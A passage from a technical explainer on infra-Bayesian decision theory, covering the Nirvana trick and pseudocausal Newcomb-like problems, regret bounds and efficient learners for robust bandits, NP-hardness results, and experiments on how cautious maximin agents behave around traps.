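Infinite reward complicates the rest of the theory. The signed measures that Kosoy and Appel use can't put negative weight on Nirvana, because some policies would then be worth minus infinity. To combine hypotheses into a prior, one has to remove Nirvana and put it back afterwards. When the agent updates, it has to discard members that give Nirvana any probability on the branches it has ruled out, because the constant that records the value of those branches would otherwise become infinite.

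In an alternative version, Nirvana gives a reward of 1, the highest ordinary reward, at every step forever. Appel considers this version cleaner and closer to learning theory, but it can represent fewer problems. This version excludes a false prediction only if the chance of reaching Nirvana is worth more to the agent than the reward it loses through the false prediction.

For example, suppose that total payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that an emergency happens 1% of the time. When there is no emergency, Omega gives the agent 0.5 if it predicts that the agent would help in an emergency, and nothing otherwise. An agent that helps in an emergency gets 0. If Omega predicts correctly, a policy of helping is worth 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent won't help, the agent gets nothing 99% of the time and reaches Nirvana the other 1%, when it helps and contradicts the prediction.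 If Nirvana's reward is infinite, this environment has infinite value and can't be the worst case. If Nirvana's reward is only 1, the environment is worth 0.01 and becomes the worst case. The agent would then take a sure 0.1 over dealing with Omega, even though dealing with an accurate Omega is worth 0.495.

The weaker reward also fails if the test of the prediction comes so late that the agent heavily discounts the rewards that follow. It works better when the same problem repeats many times, because a predictor that keeps making the same mistake will probably fail a test eventually. For a patient agent, the top reward from then on outweighs the earlier losses.

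### Predictions that are never tested

Even infinite reward doesn't help if the agent never gets a chance to prove Omega wrong. In *transparent Newcomb*, the agent sees what both boxes hold before it chooses. Omega puts 10 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone after seeing it full.

Suppose an agent would one-box if it saw the box full and two-box if it saw it empty. If Omega predicts this correctly, the agent gets 10. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing the box full, it leaves the box empty, and the agent takes both boxes and gets 1. The agent can't refute this prediction because it never sees a full box. Its worst case is therefore 1, the same as for an agent that always two-boxes, so the theory ranks the two policies equally, even though the first gets 10 from an accurate predictor and the second gets 1.

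The trick does work if Omega leaves the box empty only when it predicts that the agent would two-box on seeing an *empty* box. An agent that would one-box on seeing an empty box would then refute the prediction if Omega left the box empty. The worst case for this agent is therefore a full box, and it can take both boxes and get 11.

Appel attributes the difference to what the agent gains from its policy. Perfect predictors cause no difficulty when the agent accepts a loss in a bad situation to stop that situation from arising, but they do when it gives something up in a good situation to make that situation possible, because a false prediction can then keep the agent out of it.

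Problems that the trick can handle are *pseudocausal*. Informally, what happens in such a problem can't depend on what the agent would do in circumstances that have probability zero. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) formally defines a problem as pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that any policy π is also optimal whenever everything that can happen under π is compatible with π*.

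Transparent Newcomb fails this test. An agent that always two-boxes finds the box empty and gets 1. Two-boxing when the box is empty is compatible with the optimal policy of one-boxing only when the box is full, but always two-boxing isn't optimal. The other optimal policy, one-boxing whatever the agent sees, fails for a similar reason.

Kosoy suggested on AXRP that pseudocausality might serve as a fairness condition for decision problems. Some such condition is necessary, because Omega could always punish agents of one particular design, and no theory should have to do well in that case. Kosoy wasn't sure pseudocausality was the right one. Someone who thinks one-boxing is clearly correct in transparent Newcomb will find the condition too convenient, because it excludes a case the theory gets wrong.

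Randomness can also make the theory succeed here. If Omega sometimes fills the box by mistake, the agent has some chance of seeing it full and refuting a false prediction. Refuting it earns infinite reward, so any chance above zero is enough. The agent can also add noise itself, by letting a biased coin occasionally reverse its intended action. Omega predicts the intention and fills the box according to the action that would result. When the coin reverses the action, Omega therefore fills the box if it thinks the agent intends to two-box, and the agent can prove Omega wrong by intending to one-box. Kosoy called this "a little hacky", though she noted that learning algorithms often need random exploration anyway.

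Appel describes two further solutions. One assigns infinitesimal probabilities to circumstances that would otherwise have probability zero, which makes the mathematics considerably harder. The other drops the requirement that a hypothesis come from a set of environments. A partial hypothesis can then directly assign a full box and a payoff of 10 to the policy of one-boxing when the box is full. Appel calls such hypotheses *acausal*. They work without Nirvana, and the theorem about UDT applies to them.

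### From infinite reward to contradiction

Infinite reward for an event that never happens looks contrived, and Kosoy said on AXRP that she first introduced it as an ad hoc device. She and Appel later found a more natural interpretation, in which a false prediction leads to an empty set of distributions. An empty set represents a contradiction, because it leaves nothing that could happen next. The minimum over an empty set is infinity by convention, so the infinite reward follows from the worst-case rule. Appel has since claimed that the trick follows directly from the most elegant form of the mathematics.

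Appel's 2020 theorems give this claim some support. They show that any pseudocausal hypothesis without Nirvana has an equivalent version with Nirvana that comes from a set of environments, and that removing Nirvana gives back the original hypothesis. The same belief can therefore be written with or without the infinite reward. But someone still has to put the assumption that Omega predicts correctly into the hypothesis.

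Gelb uses contradictions from the start, in a version of the theory called *fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*. The agent has losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, and it minimises its worst expected loss. A *contribution* is a list of weights on outcomes that add up to at most 1, and any missing weight is the probability of a contradiction. A *supracontribution* is a closed convex set of contributions that contains the all-zero contribution and every contribution obtained by lowering a member's weights. The degree to which a distribution belongs to such a set is the largest number between 0 and 1 that one can multiply it by and still get a member of the set.

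Gelb models a predictor with states that record the policy Omega has predicted and the observations so far. At the start of each round, any prediction is possible. While the agent follows the predicted policy, the problem's own probabilities determine what it sees next. If it deviates, only the zero contribution remains. When the round ends, Omega makes a new prediction.

In XOR blackmail, for example, suppose the owner would pay but Omega, the blackmailer, has predicted refusal. With probability 0.99 there are no termites and no letter, and the owner loses nothing. With probability 0.01 the letter arrives and the owner pays, which contradicts the prediction, so this outcome gets no weight. The weights add up to only 0.99, and the expected loss is 0. If we count $1,000,000 as a loss of 1, a correct prediction gives an expected loss of 0.01099, so the correct prediction is the worst case.

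Fuzzy infra-Bayesianism assigns a contradiction a loss of zero, which is no better than the best ordinary outcome. In a single round, it therefore has the same weakness as the version of Nirvana that gives a reward of 1 for ever. Gelb shows this with a noisy version of transparent Newcomb, in which Omega sometimes fills the box even when it expects the agent to two-box if the box is full. In one round, an agent that would one-box if the box were full has the same worst-case loss as one that always two-boxes.

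Over many rounds, the two policies have different worst cases. If Omega fills the box by mistake 1% of the time, a predictor that keeps wrongly expecting two-boxing has only a 0.7% chance of avoiding a contradiction for 500 rounds. In the long run, the worst case for an agent that would one-box is therefore a predictor that is right in most rounds. An agent that always two-boxes never contradicts the prediction, so its worst-case loss stays high.

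Gelb proves that, for pseudocausal problems that repeat many times, the lowest worst-case loss in the model approaches the lowest loss possible in the problem itself, and that policies that are optimal for the model in the long run are also optimal for the problem. An agent with this hypothesis in its prior can therefore keep its regret low in a repeated Newcomb's problem only if it learns to one-box.

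The theorem doesn't cover transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. An agent can achieve low regret in the model of that problem while expecting an empty box in every round. Gelb therefore describes infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to *functional decision theory*, a close relative of UDT that gets all these problems right. In her view, the advantage of the infra-Bayesian theory is that a learning agent can run it as code. The program by Aryal and colleagues starts with the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it doesn't test whether an agent can learn to one-box this way.

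## Learning which partial hypothesis is true

A learning agent starts with a class of partial hypotheses and has to find out from experience which one to act on. The simplest setting for studying this is the *robust bandit*, which Kosoy introduced in 2024 as the "imprecise bandit". In an ordinary bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several *arms*, each with a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. A robust bandit replaces each arm's unknown distribution with an unknown credal set.

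### The game and the benchmark

The learner knows the arms, the possible outcomes, the reward r(x, y) for getting outcome y from arm x, and a class H of partial hypotheses. One member of H, written h*, is true, but the learner doesn't know which. Kosoy and Pathak set out each of the T rounds in four steps:

1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. An adversary picks any distribution from the credal set h*(x).
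3. Chance draws an outcome y from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward r(x, y).

The adversary represents whatever h* leaves unspecified. Each round, it can pick a different distribution from the credal set, based on everything that has happened so far. Because it moves after the learner, tossing a coin to choose between two arms doesn't protect the learner unless the coin toss is itself one of the arms.

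For any hypothesis h, an arm's worst-case value and the best such value are

v_h(x) = min over P in h(x) of E_P[r(x, y)], and V_h = max over x of v_h(x).

Write V* for the best worst-case value under h*. The learner's regret is

R_T = T·V* − E[total reward over T rounds].

The aim is for R_T to grow more slowly than T whichever hypothesis is true, so that the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero.

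Suppose a bird knows that lever A releases seeds half the time. Lever B has a feeder that jams unpredictably. Under the "generous" hypothesis, B releases seeds with probability at least 0.7 on every press, and under the "stingy" hypothesis, with probability at least 0.2. V_h is then 0.7 under "generous", from pressing B, and 0.5 under "stingy", from pressing A.

Suppose "stingy" is true, but B happens to give a reward 90% of the time. A bird that only presses A has no regret, because the true hypothesis guarantees at most 0.5 per round. Agnostic learning would compare the bird with the best lever in hindsight and count a loss of 0.4 per round. The robust benchmark is easier to meet because it doesn't penalise the bird for missing B's higher reward.

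With only two levers, the bird could also meet the stricter standard by using existing algorithms for adversarial bandits. But their regret grows with the square root of the number of arms, so with a million arms they guarantee nothing useful until after more than a million rounds. For infinitely many arms, these algorithms need the reward to depend on the arm in some regular way. Kosoy's traffic planner can't assume this, because drivers may abruptly change their habits when the timing of some light crosses a threshold. The stricter standard is even harder to meet when a choice consists of many steps. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) cites a family of such problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

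### Pessimism inside a hypothesis, optimism between hypotheses

A robust bandit learner values each arm by its worst case under a given hypothesis. But it acts on the hypothesis with the highest V_h among those that still fit the data. The bird therefore starts with "generous" and presses B.

If B pays at least 70% of the time, the bird earns at least 0.7 per press, which is no less than V* under either hypothesis, so it has no regret even if "generous" is false. If B pays less often, the results are evidence against "generous". For example, if "generous" is true, the chance of two or fewer payoffs in ten presses is below 1 in 600, so a bird that sees this result can drop the hypothesis and switch to A. If B was paying 20% of the time, the bird earned 3 less on average from those ten presses than it would have earned from A.

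The same argument works in general. As long as the true hypothesis is still a candidate, the highest V_h among the candidates is at least V*. If the learner's average reward falls clearly below V*, it falls below the minimum under the hypothesis the learner is acting on, which is evidence against that hypothesis. The adversary therefore can't keep hurting the learner without giving it information. Behaving well for a thousand rounds and then badly doesn't help the adversary either, because the bird's total stays above the benchmark until the average falls below 0.7, and then the bird rejects "generous".

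If the bird instead combined the two hypotheses in a Knightian union, it would press A for ever and learn nothing about B, much like the planner who ignores all the trial data.

Ordinary bandit algorithms also rely on optimistic estimates, a principle called "optimism in the face of uncertainty". Kosoy's 2024 algorithm applies it to partial hypotheses. It keeps a *confidence set* of hypotheses that fit the data, finds the one with the highest V_h, and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome is precise enough to make the set much narrower in some direction. Then it chooses again. If Z numbers are enough to specify a hypothesis, the algorithm needs to narrow the set only about Z² times, up to logarithmic factors, before the remaining uncertainty is too small to matter.

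### Linear classes and the angle condition

Kosoy's 2024 thesis proves a regret bound for *linear* robust bandits, in which a hypothesis restricts only the mean outcome of each arm, so the adversary may use any distribution with a permitted mean. If there are finitely many outcomes, a hypothesis can still restrict the whole distribution, because each outcome can be represented as a corner of a simplex (a triangle for three outcomes, a tetrahedron for four), and the mean is then the full list of probabilities.

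The restrictions on the mean must be equations, not inequalities, and they must be linear in the numbers that specify the hypothesis. The reward must be a convex function of the outcome and can't change too steeply. Under these assumptions, the regret is at most about

R · Z² · W^(5/6) · √T / S,

ignoring constants, logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with T. Here W is the number of equations. R is a kind of condition number, which is large when the equations respond much more strongly to some changes in the hypothesis than to others. S describes an angle.

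The bound doesn't depend on the number of arms, so it also covers the traffic planner, who chooses from infinitely many timings. Because the regret grows like √T, quadrupling the number of days halves the planner's average daily shortfall. No algorithm can improve on √T in general, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case with a known lower bound of that order. The regret grows only logarithmically in T when there is a fixed gap between arms, for example when every inferior arm's best case falls short of the best arm's worst case by some fixed margin.

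The angle S is easiest to see when the possible mean outcomes form a disc of radius 1. For each arm, a hypothesis then determines a straight line, and the adversary may choose any mean on the chord where the line crosses the disc. If the line is horizontal at height a and the reward is the horizontal coordinate, the worst case is the left end of the chord, where the reward is −√(1 − a²).

If the line passes through the centre, the worst case is −1. A learner that places the line 0.02 too high calculates −0.9998, which is almost right. If the line is instead at height 0.98, near the top of the disc, the worst case is about −0.2. A learner that places this line 0.02 too high calculates 0. The same small error about the hypothesis causes a thousand times the error in the arm's value here, because the line is almost tangent to the disc.

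The *transversality condition* excludes lines that are too close to tangent. For a cutoff S between 0 and 1, every point on the line outside the disc must be at least S times as far from the disc as from the chord. In this example, the largest S that works is half the length of the chord, which is 1 for a line through the centre, about 0.2 at height 0.98, and 0 for a tangent. Kosoy proves that some dependence on S is unavoidable.

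If the set of possible means has flat sides, as a simplex does, S can be small but never zero. S equals 1 in Kosoy's example of the doctor who chooses doses.

The same lower bound shows why the restrictions have to be equations. In the limiting case, the learner picks a direction in D-dimensional space, and the adversary answers with a point in a ball. The reward is high when the point lies in the learner's direction and low when it lies in the opposite one. The hypothesis is an inequality that keeps the adversary's point out of one cap of the ball, but the learner doesn't know which cap. A direction is safer than the others only if the point opposite it lies in the forbidden cap. Each failed attempt rules out only the caps that contain the point the adversary just used, and in high dimensions there are very many caps to try. The regret can grow like T^((D−3)/(D−1)), which for D = 103 is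 about T^0.98, so the learner makes almost no progress in any realistic time.

### From single choices to sequences of choices

Appel and Kosoy generalise these results to any class of partial hypotheses, including hypotheses about decisions made over many steps. They adapt the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which measures how much reward a learner has to give up to tell the hypotheses apart. Foster and colleagues introduced it for hypotheses that give exact probabilities.

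Let M be the learner's current forecast of what each action would bring. The learner chooses a distribution p over actions. Some hypotheses in the class will be hard to distinguish from M if the learner acts according to p. For each of these, one takes V_h minus the reward that M predicts for p. The coefficient is the largest such shortfall, when the learner has chosen p to make it as small as possible:

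dec_ε(M) = min over p, max over h in H of V_h − E_p[value under M], where the average squared distance from M to h under p is at most ε².

Suppose the bird forecasts that lever A gives a reward half the time and lever B 20% of the time. If it presses only A, it can't distinguish this forecast from "generous", under which it could earn 0.7 per press instead of 0.5, so the shortfall is 0.2. For ε² = 0.01, pressing B about 7.4% of the time is just enough to distinguish the two. That leaves only "stingy", under which testing B causes a shortfall of 0.3 × 0.074, or about 0.022.

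Appel and Kosoy had to change the usual measure of distance, because a wide credal set can contain a narrow one but not the other way round. A lever that pays exactly 80% of the time satisfies "at least 70%", so the distance from "exactly 80%" to "at least 70%" is zero. The distance in the other direction isn't zero, because a lever that pays at least 70% of the time may pay 95% of the time. They also softened the cutoff at ε², so that hypotheses slightly beyond it still count in part.

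Their algorithm needs an estimator to supply the forecasts, and the one they build works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who gains wealth if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds differ from it. The odds keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep winning forever. This limits the total squared distance between the market's forecasts and the true hypothesis. With a thousand hypotheses, that total stays below about 12.2 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are.

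The market also needs a pessimistic bettor, who profits when the forecasts overestimate the reward. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm pays at least 0.7, and the arm actually pays 0.8 every time. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with that hypothesis, so the hypothesis's own bettor can't profit from correcting it. Without the pessimistic bettor, the learner would keep expecting too much.

The algorithm's regret is at most 2T times the coefficient, plus terms for the market's overestimates and for the small chance that its error limits fail. The coefficient is evaluated with ε² equal to the limit on total error divided by T, so if it shrinks in proportion to ε, this bound is about √T. Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound. The two bounds can be far apart. If the coefficient shrinks like √ε, for example, the upper bound is about T^(3/4) and the lower bound about T^(1/2). They are still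 close enough to settle whether learning is possible at a reasonable rate. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^q for any fixed q less than 1. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and a good enough estimator exists, their algorithm keeps regret below T^q for some q less than 1.

For linear robust bandits, this approach improves the dependence on the number of parameters from Z² to Z, which matches what is possible for ordinary linear bandits.

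Appel and Kosoy also apply it to *robust Markov decision processes*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. In a robust one, they determine only a credal set. For example, a household robot may have good probabilities for how its own arm moves and how objects fall, but know only a range of things that the people around it might do. The learner plays T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. Here S counts states and has nothing to do with the angle. The expected reward still to come in an episode must be at most 1 for at least one permitted behaviour of the environment. The regret is then at most about

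H · √(S³ · A · T),

up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3), though it didn't require this limit on rewards. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret of order √T.

### A learner that runs in polynomial time

A regret bound covers how many rounds a learner needs but not how long each choice takes to compute. Limited computing power is the main reason for using partial hypotheses, so a learner that needs exponential time would defeat their purpose. Kosoy and Pathak published the first efficient learner for a class of linear robust bandits in October 2026.

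They call a learner efficient if its computing time is polynomial in T and in the length of the problem's description, and its regret is at most T^(1−α) times a polynomial in that length, for some fixed α above zero. Requiring only that regret grow more slowly than T would be too weak, because a learner that needs exponential time could meet that condition by postponing its calculations until enough data had arrived for that time to count as polynomial in T.

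In their setting, the arms x and the outcomes y each fill a ball, and the reward is a linear function of both. A hypothesis permits a mean outcome m for arm x if

C·m + B·x + d = 0,

where the matrices B and C and the vector d are unknown. There must be a permitted mean for every arm, and the transversality condition must hold.

Their warm-up algorithm joins the arm and the mean outcome into a single vector w = (1, x, m), which makes the equation linear in w. All permitted vectors therefore lie in one flat subspace, which the learner has to discover. If the learner could see the means exactly, every observation outside the span of the earlier ones would reveal a new direction in the subspace, and it would soon have them all. But it sees only random outcomes, so it uses an *ellipsoid* (a stretched ball) to represent the vectors it currently treats as permitted.

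The ellipsoid starts as a small ball, and the learner works in blocks of n rounds, playing one arm throughout each block. If some arm has no permitted mean inside the ellipsoid, the learner plays that arm. Otherwise, it computes each arm's worst-case reward over the means inside the ellipsoid and plays the arm whose worst case is highest. At the end of the block, it averages the n outcomes. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

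This is again optimism between hypotheses. The learner assumes the adversary has no more options than the data require, so it tends to overestimate what each arm guarantees. The learner may never discover some options that the adversary never uses, but those options don't reduce its reward.

The choice of n determines the regret. An average of n outcomes has a random error of about 1/√n, so the ellipsoid stays within roughly that distance of the true subspace. By the transversality condition, an error of this size changes an arm's worst-case value by at most a constant times 1/√n.

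When the average falls inside the ellipsoid, the reward in that block was at least the worst case the learner had computed for the arm. The learner chose the arm with the highest worst case, which is at least V* minus about 1/√n, so the block's regret is at most about n × 1/√n = √n. There are at most T/n such blocks, so their total regret is at most about T/√n.

When the average falls outside, the block may have gone badly throughout, and its regret may be of order n. But each enlargement multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed factor, and the volume can't grow without limit, so there are only about log n blocks of this kind. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total regret is about

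n + T/√n.

Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. The two are equal when n = T/√n, which gives n = T^(2/3). The regret is then also about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, the learner should use a hundred blocks of 10,000 rounds, and each term is about 10,000.

With fixed blocks, the learner may have to finish 10,000 rounds with an arm that was clearly disappointing after fifty. Kosoy and Pathak's main algorithm instead ends a block as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It also replaces the ellipsoid's hard boundary with a penalty, λ times p, where p measures how far a vector lies from the ellipsoid's centre and equals 1 on the boundary. An arm's score is the lowest sum of reward and penalty over all outcomes, so outcomes outside the ellipsoid also count, but they count less the further out they are. After n rounds with the same arm, the learner computes p for the average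 outcome so far and ends the block once n·p reaches 1.

With this rule, each block adds about λ to the regret, and there are only about log T blocks. The penalty adds about 1/λ per round, so the total is about λ + T/λ. This is smallest at λ = √T, which gives regret of about √T. For a million rounds, each term is about 1,000 instead of 10,000. Up to logarithmic factors, no learner can do better. However, the bound depends more heavily on the angle than Kosoy's 2024 bound does, growing with 1/S² instead of 1/S.

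To choose an arm, the learner must find the highest of many minima, which is often hard. Here a standard duality argument turns each minimum into a maximum, leaving a single maximisation over the arm and some extra variables. This problem is quadratic and has a fixed number of constraints (six for the main algorithm), however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. An algorithm by Daniel Bienstock solves such problems to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

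Kosoy and Pathak say that they proved most of the T^(2/3) result themselves, and that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved it to √T after they gave it their notes. AI models also drafted the detailed proofs in the appendix, and Kosoy and Pathak revised them over many rounds.

### Small changes that make the problem intractable

Kosoy and Pathak show that their efficient learner is close to the limit of what is possible. Several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, which means that an efficient learner for them would also solve a vast range of problems for which nobody has found an efficient algorithm:

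- The outcomes fill a simplex instead of a ball.
- The arms fill a polytope, such as a cube, instead of a ball.
- The matrix C, which multiplies the mean outcome in the equation, may itself depend linearly on the arm.

In these cases, it is hard to find the arm with the best worst case even if the learner already knows which hypothesis is true. For the cube, the proof uses a problem called MAX-CUT. Given some points with links between certain pairs, the task is to split the points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups.

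In the bandit version of this problem, each arm assigns every point i a number xᵢ between −1 and 1. Under the hypothesis, part of the mean outcome must be proportional to the differences xᵢ − xⱼ across the links. The reward is the one remaining coordinate of the outcome, and the adversary makes it as low as the ball allows. Larger differences leave less room in the ball for a low reward, so the best arm is the one with the largest sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all links.

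This sum is always largest at a corner of the cube, where every number is −1 or 1. Each corner splits the points into two groups. A link between the groups adds 4 to the sum, and a link inside a group adds 0, so the best arm gives the split that cuts the most links. For three points that are all linked, the best arm separates one point from the other two, cutting two of the three links for a sum of 8. If the arms filled a ball instead of a cube, finding the largest sum would be a routine eigenvalue calculation.

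An efficient learner would also provide an efficient way to find a nearly optimal arm for a known hypothesis. One could run the learner in a simulation where that hypothesis is true and the adversary always picks the worst outcome the hypothesis permits. If the learner's regret is low, most of the arms it plays must be nearly optimal, so the arm it plays in a randomly chosen round probably is too.

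The result about simplexes matters most in practice, because any problem with a finite list of outcomes has this form. Kosoy's medical example has eight outcomes, one for each combination of the three symptoms. Its angle S is as good as possible, so the doctor can learn from few patient visits, but the computation may be hard when there are many symptoms and drugs. The hardness results only rule out a learner that is fast on every problem in the class, so a narrower class may have an efficient learner. Problems with a short list of arms all have one, because an existing algorithm for adversarial bandits is enough.

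Kosoy and Pathak construct a class of hypotheses that is hard to learn even though the best arm under any known hypothesis can be found quickly.

### What the bounds leave out

The efficient learner handles only single choices with linear equations. Appel and Kosoy's bound covers sequences of choices, but only in *tabular* problems, where the learner treats every state separately. The bound depends on S³, where S is the number of states, so with a million states it guarantees nothing until after more than 10^18 episodes.

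Reinforcement learning programs usually handle large problems by *function approximation*, fitting an adjustable function, such as a neural network, instead of filling in a table. Appel and Kosoy's general theorem could apply to such classes, but only after someone bounds the coefficient and builds a suitable estimator for each one. Appel and Kosoy have done this for linear bandits and for tables. Kosoy's thesis also lists as an open problem how to replace the number of parameters with a complexity measure that suits non-linear classes.

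All of these bounds also assume that the learner can recover from its mistakes. In a bandit, the same arms are available every round with the same credal sets. The adversary may respond to an early mistake by behaving as badly as it can, but the benchmark V* already allows for that. In the robust Markov decision processes, damage can last only until the end of an episode, because the next one begins from the same starting state. The bounds therefore don't cover environments with traps, where a single experiment can do permanent harm.

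## How cautious the agent is and what caution costs

The maximin rule guarantees a minimum expected value, which suggests that an agent following it would behave safely. Some evidence on this comes from the program by Aryal and colleagues, which can handle only small problems where one round doesn't affect the next. They ran it in four trials, and only the last included a serious danger.

### Three trials without a trap

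The first trial checked that the program behaves like a Bayesian when it has no Knightian uncertainty. An infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent faced the same four two-lever problems, and both started with the same list of possible payoff rates, all equally likely. The infra-Bayesian agent stored this belief as a single a-measure, so it had nothing to minimise over. Given the same random numbers, the two agents had identical regret throughout. This is good evidence that the code works, but the trial didn't test caution.

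In the second trial, each lever's chance of paying could change every round, and the agent didn't know how. The chance stayed between 0.3 and 0.7 for lever 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for lever 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always pressed lever 2, which has the better worst case. It was compared with Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of chances. A Bayesian agent that is certain the chances are 0.7 and 0.4 always presses lever 1, and if they are really 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 per round compared with pressing the better lever. The infra-Bayesian agent loses at most 0.3 per round, when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4.

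These rivals are easy to beat. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted rates would also choose lever 2, because its average rate is 0.6 and lever 1's is 0.5. They argue that the limits alone don't determine a prior, so a Bayesian has to add an assumption that could be wrong. That is true, but the trial only shows the harm from an extreme assumption.

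The infra-Bayesian agent also learns nothing in this trial. If lever 1 gives a reward 70% of the time and lever 2 gives one 40% of the time, the agent keeps pressing lever 2 and after a thousand rounds has about 300 fewer rewards than lever 1 would have given. Aryal and colleagues defend this behaviour on the grounds that a hostile mechanism could make lever 1 look attractive and then lower its rate once the agent switched. They also concede that the agent's regret, measured against the better lever, grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The benchmark for robust bandits requires a reward of only 0.4 per round here, so the agent has no regret by that measure, and a regret bound based on it would not reveal the loss.

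In the third trial, the version of Newcomb's problem already described, the agent always found the best policy. Aryal and colleagues report equally good results in Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which the agent chooses between two cities and Death waits in the one he predicted it would choose.

### The trap bandit

In the fourth trial, one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, nothing else can happen. In a risky world, the better lever also has a small chance of making the agent lose 1,000. The Bayesian agents assign a probability to being in a risky world. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether its world is safe or risky, but assigns ordinary probabilities to which lever is better.

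| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |

These Bayesians are greedy, meaning they always press the lever with the higher expected reward. The regret figures are expected losses, so pressing the trapped lever adds to regret even when no catastrophe follows.

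The numbers are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which each press of the trapped lever has a 1% chance of catastrophe. The trapped lever is then worth 0.7 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −9.3 on average, 9.6 less than the other lever's 0.3. A regret of 9.6 therefore corresponds to one press of the trapped lever, and 960 to 100 presses. In a safe world, each press of the worse lever adds 0.4 to the regret, so 39.6 corresponds to 99 presses.

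The infra-Bayesian agent assigns the better lever a worst-case value of −9.3, so it looks for the lever that gives a reward less often and stays with it. In a risky world, it typically presses the trapped lever once before settling on the other. It behaves the same way in a safe world, and so loses 0.4 in almost every round. Because it rarely presses the better lever, it gets very little evidence that the lever is harmless. Even a hundred presses without a catastrophe would be weak evidence, because a trapped lever has a 37% chance of producing that result.

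The Bayesian with the wrong prior presses the better lever until a catastrophe happens. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 presses is 63%, close to the observed rate of 65%. Aryal and colleagues also tested Bayesians that use *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts as if it were true. With the wrong prior, this lowered the catastrophe rate only to 64.5%. With the right prior, the rate was 7.5%, higher than the greedy Bayesian's.

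In the mostly risky worlds, the greedy Bayesian with the right prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent, and a much less accurate prior would have been enough. If a Bayesian gives the risky world a probability of α, it values the better lever at 0.7 − 10α, which is more than 0.3 only if α is below 0.04. A Bayesian that started with α at 10% or 50% would therefore have avoided the trap too. The Bayesian that did badly had α at only 1%, although the world was risky 99% of the time.

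The same threshold determines whether the infra-Bayesian agent's caution raises or lowers its average reward. If only 1% of worlds are risky, the better lever averages 0.6 per press, catastrophes included, so an agent that settles for 0.3 gives up half of the expected reward. In the trial, this caution protected the agent from a catastrophe that the Bayesian agent suffered in 1.5% of runs. A designer who has no idea how common risky worlds are may still find this trade-off reasonable.

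The infra-Bayesian agent is cautious here because Aryal and colleagues combined the safe and risky hypotheses in a Knightian union. In Kosoy's standard set-up, the agent would instead have a prior over the two. Since each hypothesis gives exact probabilities, the agent would be an ordinary Bayesian, with the same dependence on its prior. How cautious an agent is depends both on the maximin rule and on which uncertainties the designer leaves without probabilities.

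### Traps and missing hypotheses are separate problems

In the trap bandit, the true world was always among the hypotheses, so the setting was realizable. Even the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior gave the true hypothesis a weight of 0.005, so its total log loss could exceed that of the true hypothesis by at most eight bits. The agent still suffered a catastrophe in most runs, because it could learn about the trap only by setting it off.

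A trap in the strict sense does permanent damage. The trap bandit doesn't qualify, because losing 1,000 doesn't affect the levers in the next round. Suppose a bird has lever A, which is known to pay 0.7 every round, and a new lever C. Under one hypothesis, C pays 0.9 every round, and under the other, the first press kills the bird. If the bird never presses C, its regret under the first hypothesis grows by 0.2 per round. If it does press C, its regret under the second grows by 0.7 per round from then on. The bird can't keep its average regret low under both hypotheses, however long it has to learn, because the only way to find out which is true is to press C, which could kill it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, note that traps make regret bounds impossible in general environments.

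In an interview, Filan (2021) asked Kosoy what guarantees would apply to someone who adopted the theory at age 40. Kosoy expected the usual guarantees to hold from then on, but only relative to what was still possible after anything irreversible the person had already done. Kosoy said that learning theory usually assumes a reversible environment, and that dealing with irreversible mistakes is a different question.

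Kosoy has also argued that something like the absence of traps is enough to make a class of partial hypotheses learnable. For example, if time is divided into episodes that don't affect each other and the agent has finitely many hypotheses, then a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits can treat each hypothesis as an arm and learn which one to follow. The bird can't learn about lever C this way, because its death in one episode would prevent all later ones.

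### How different agents treat the new lever

Suppose the bird gives 90% probability to the hypothesis that C is good and 10% to the hypothesis that C is fatal. If it uses these weights, pressing C is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 per round, compared with 0.7 for A. A patient bird therefore presses C and accepts a 10% chance of death, whether it is Bayesian or infra-Bayesian. If it instead combines the hypotheses in a Knightian union, C has a worst-case value of 0, so the bird never presses it. If C is in fact good, the bird gets 0.2 less per round than it would by pressing C, for as long as it lives.

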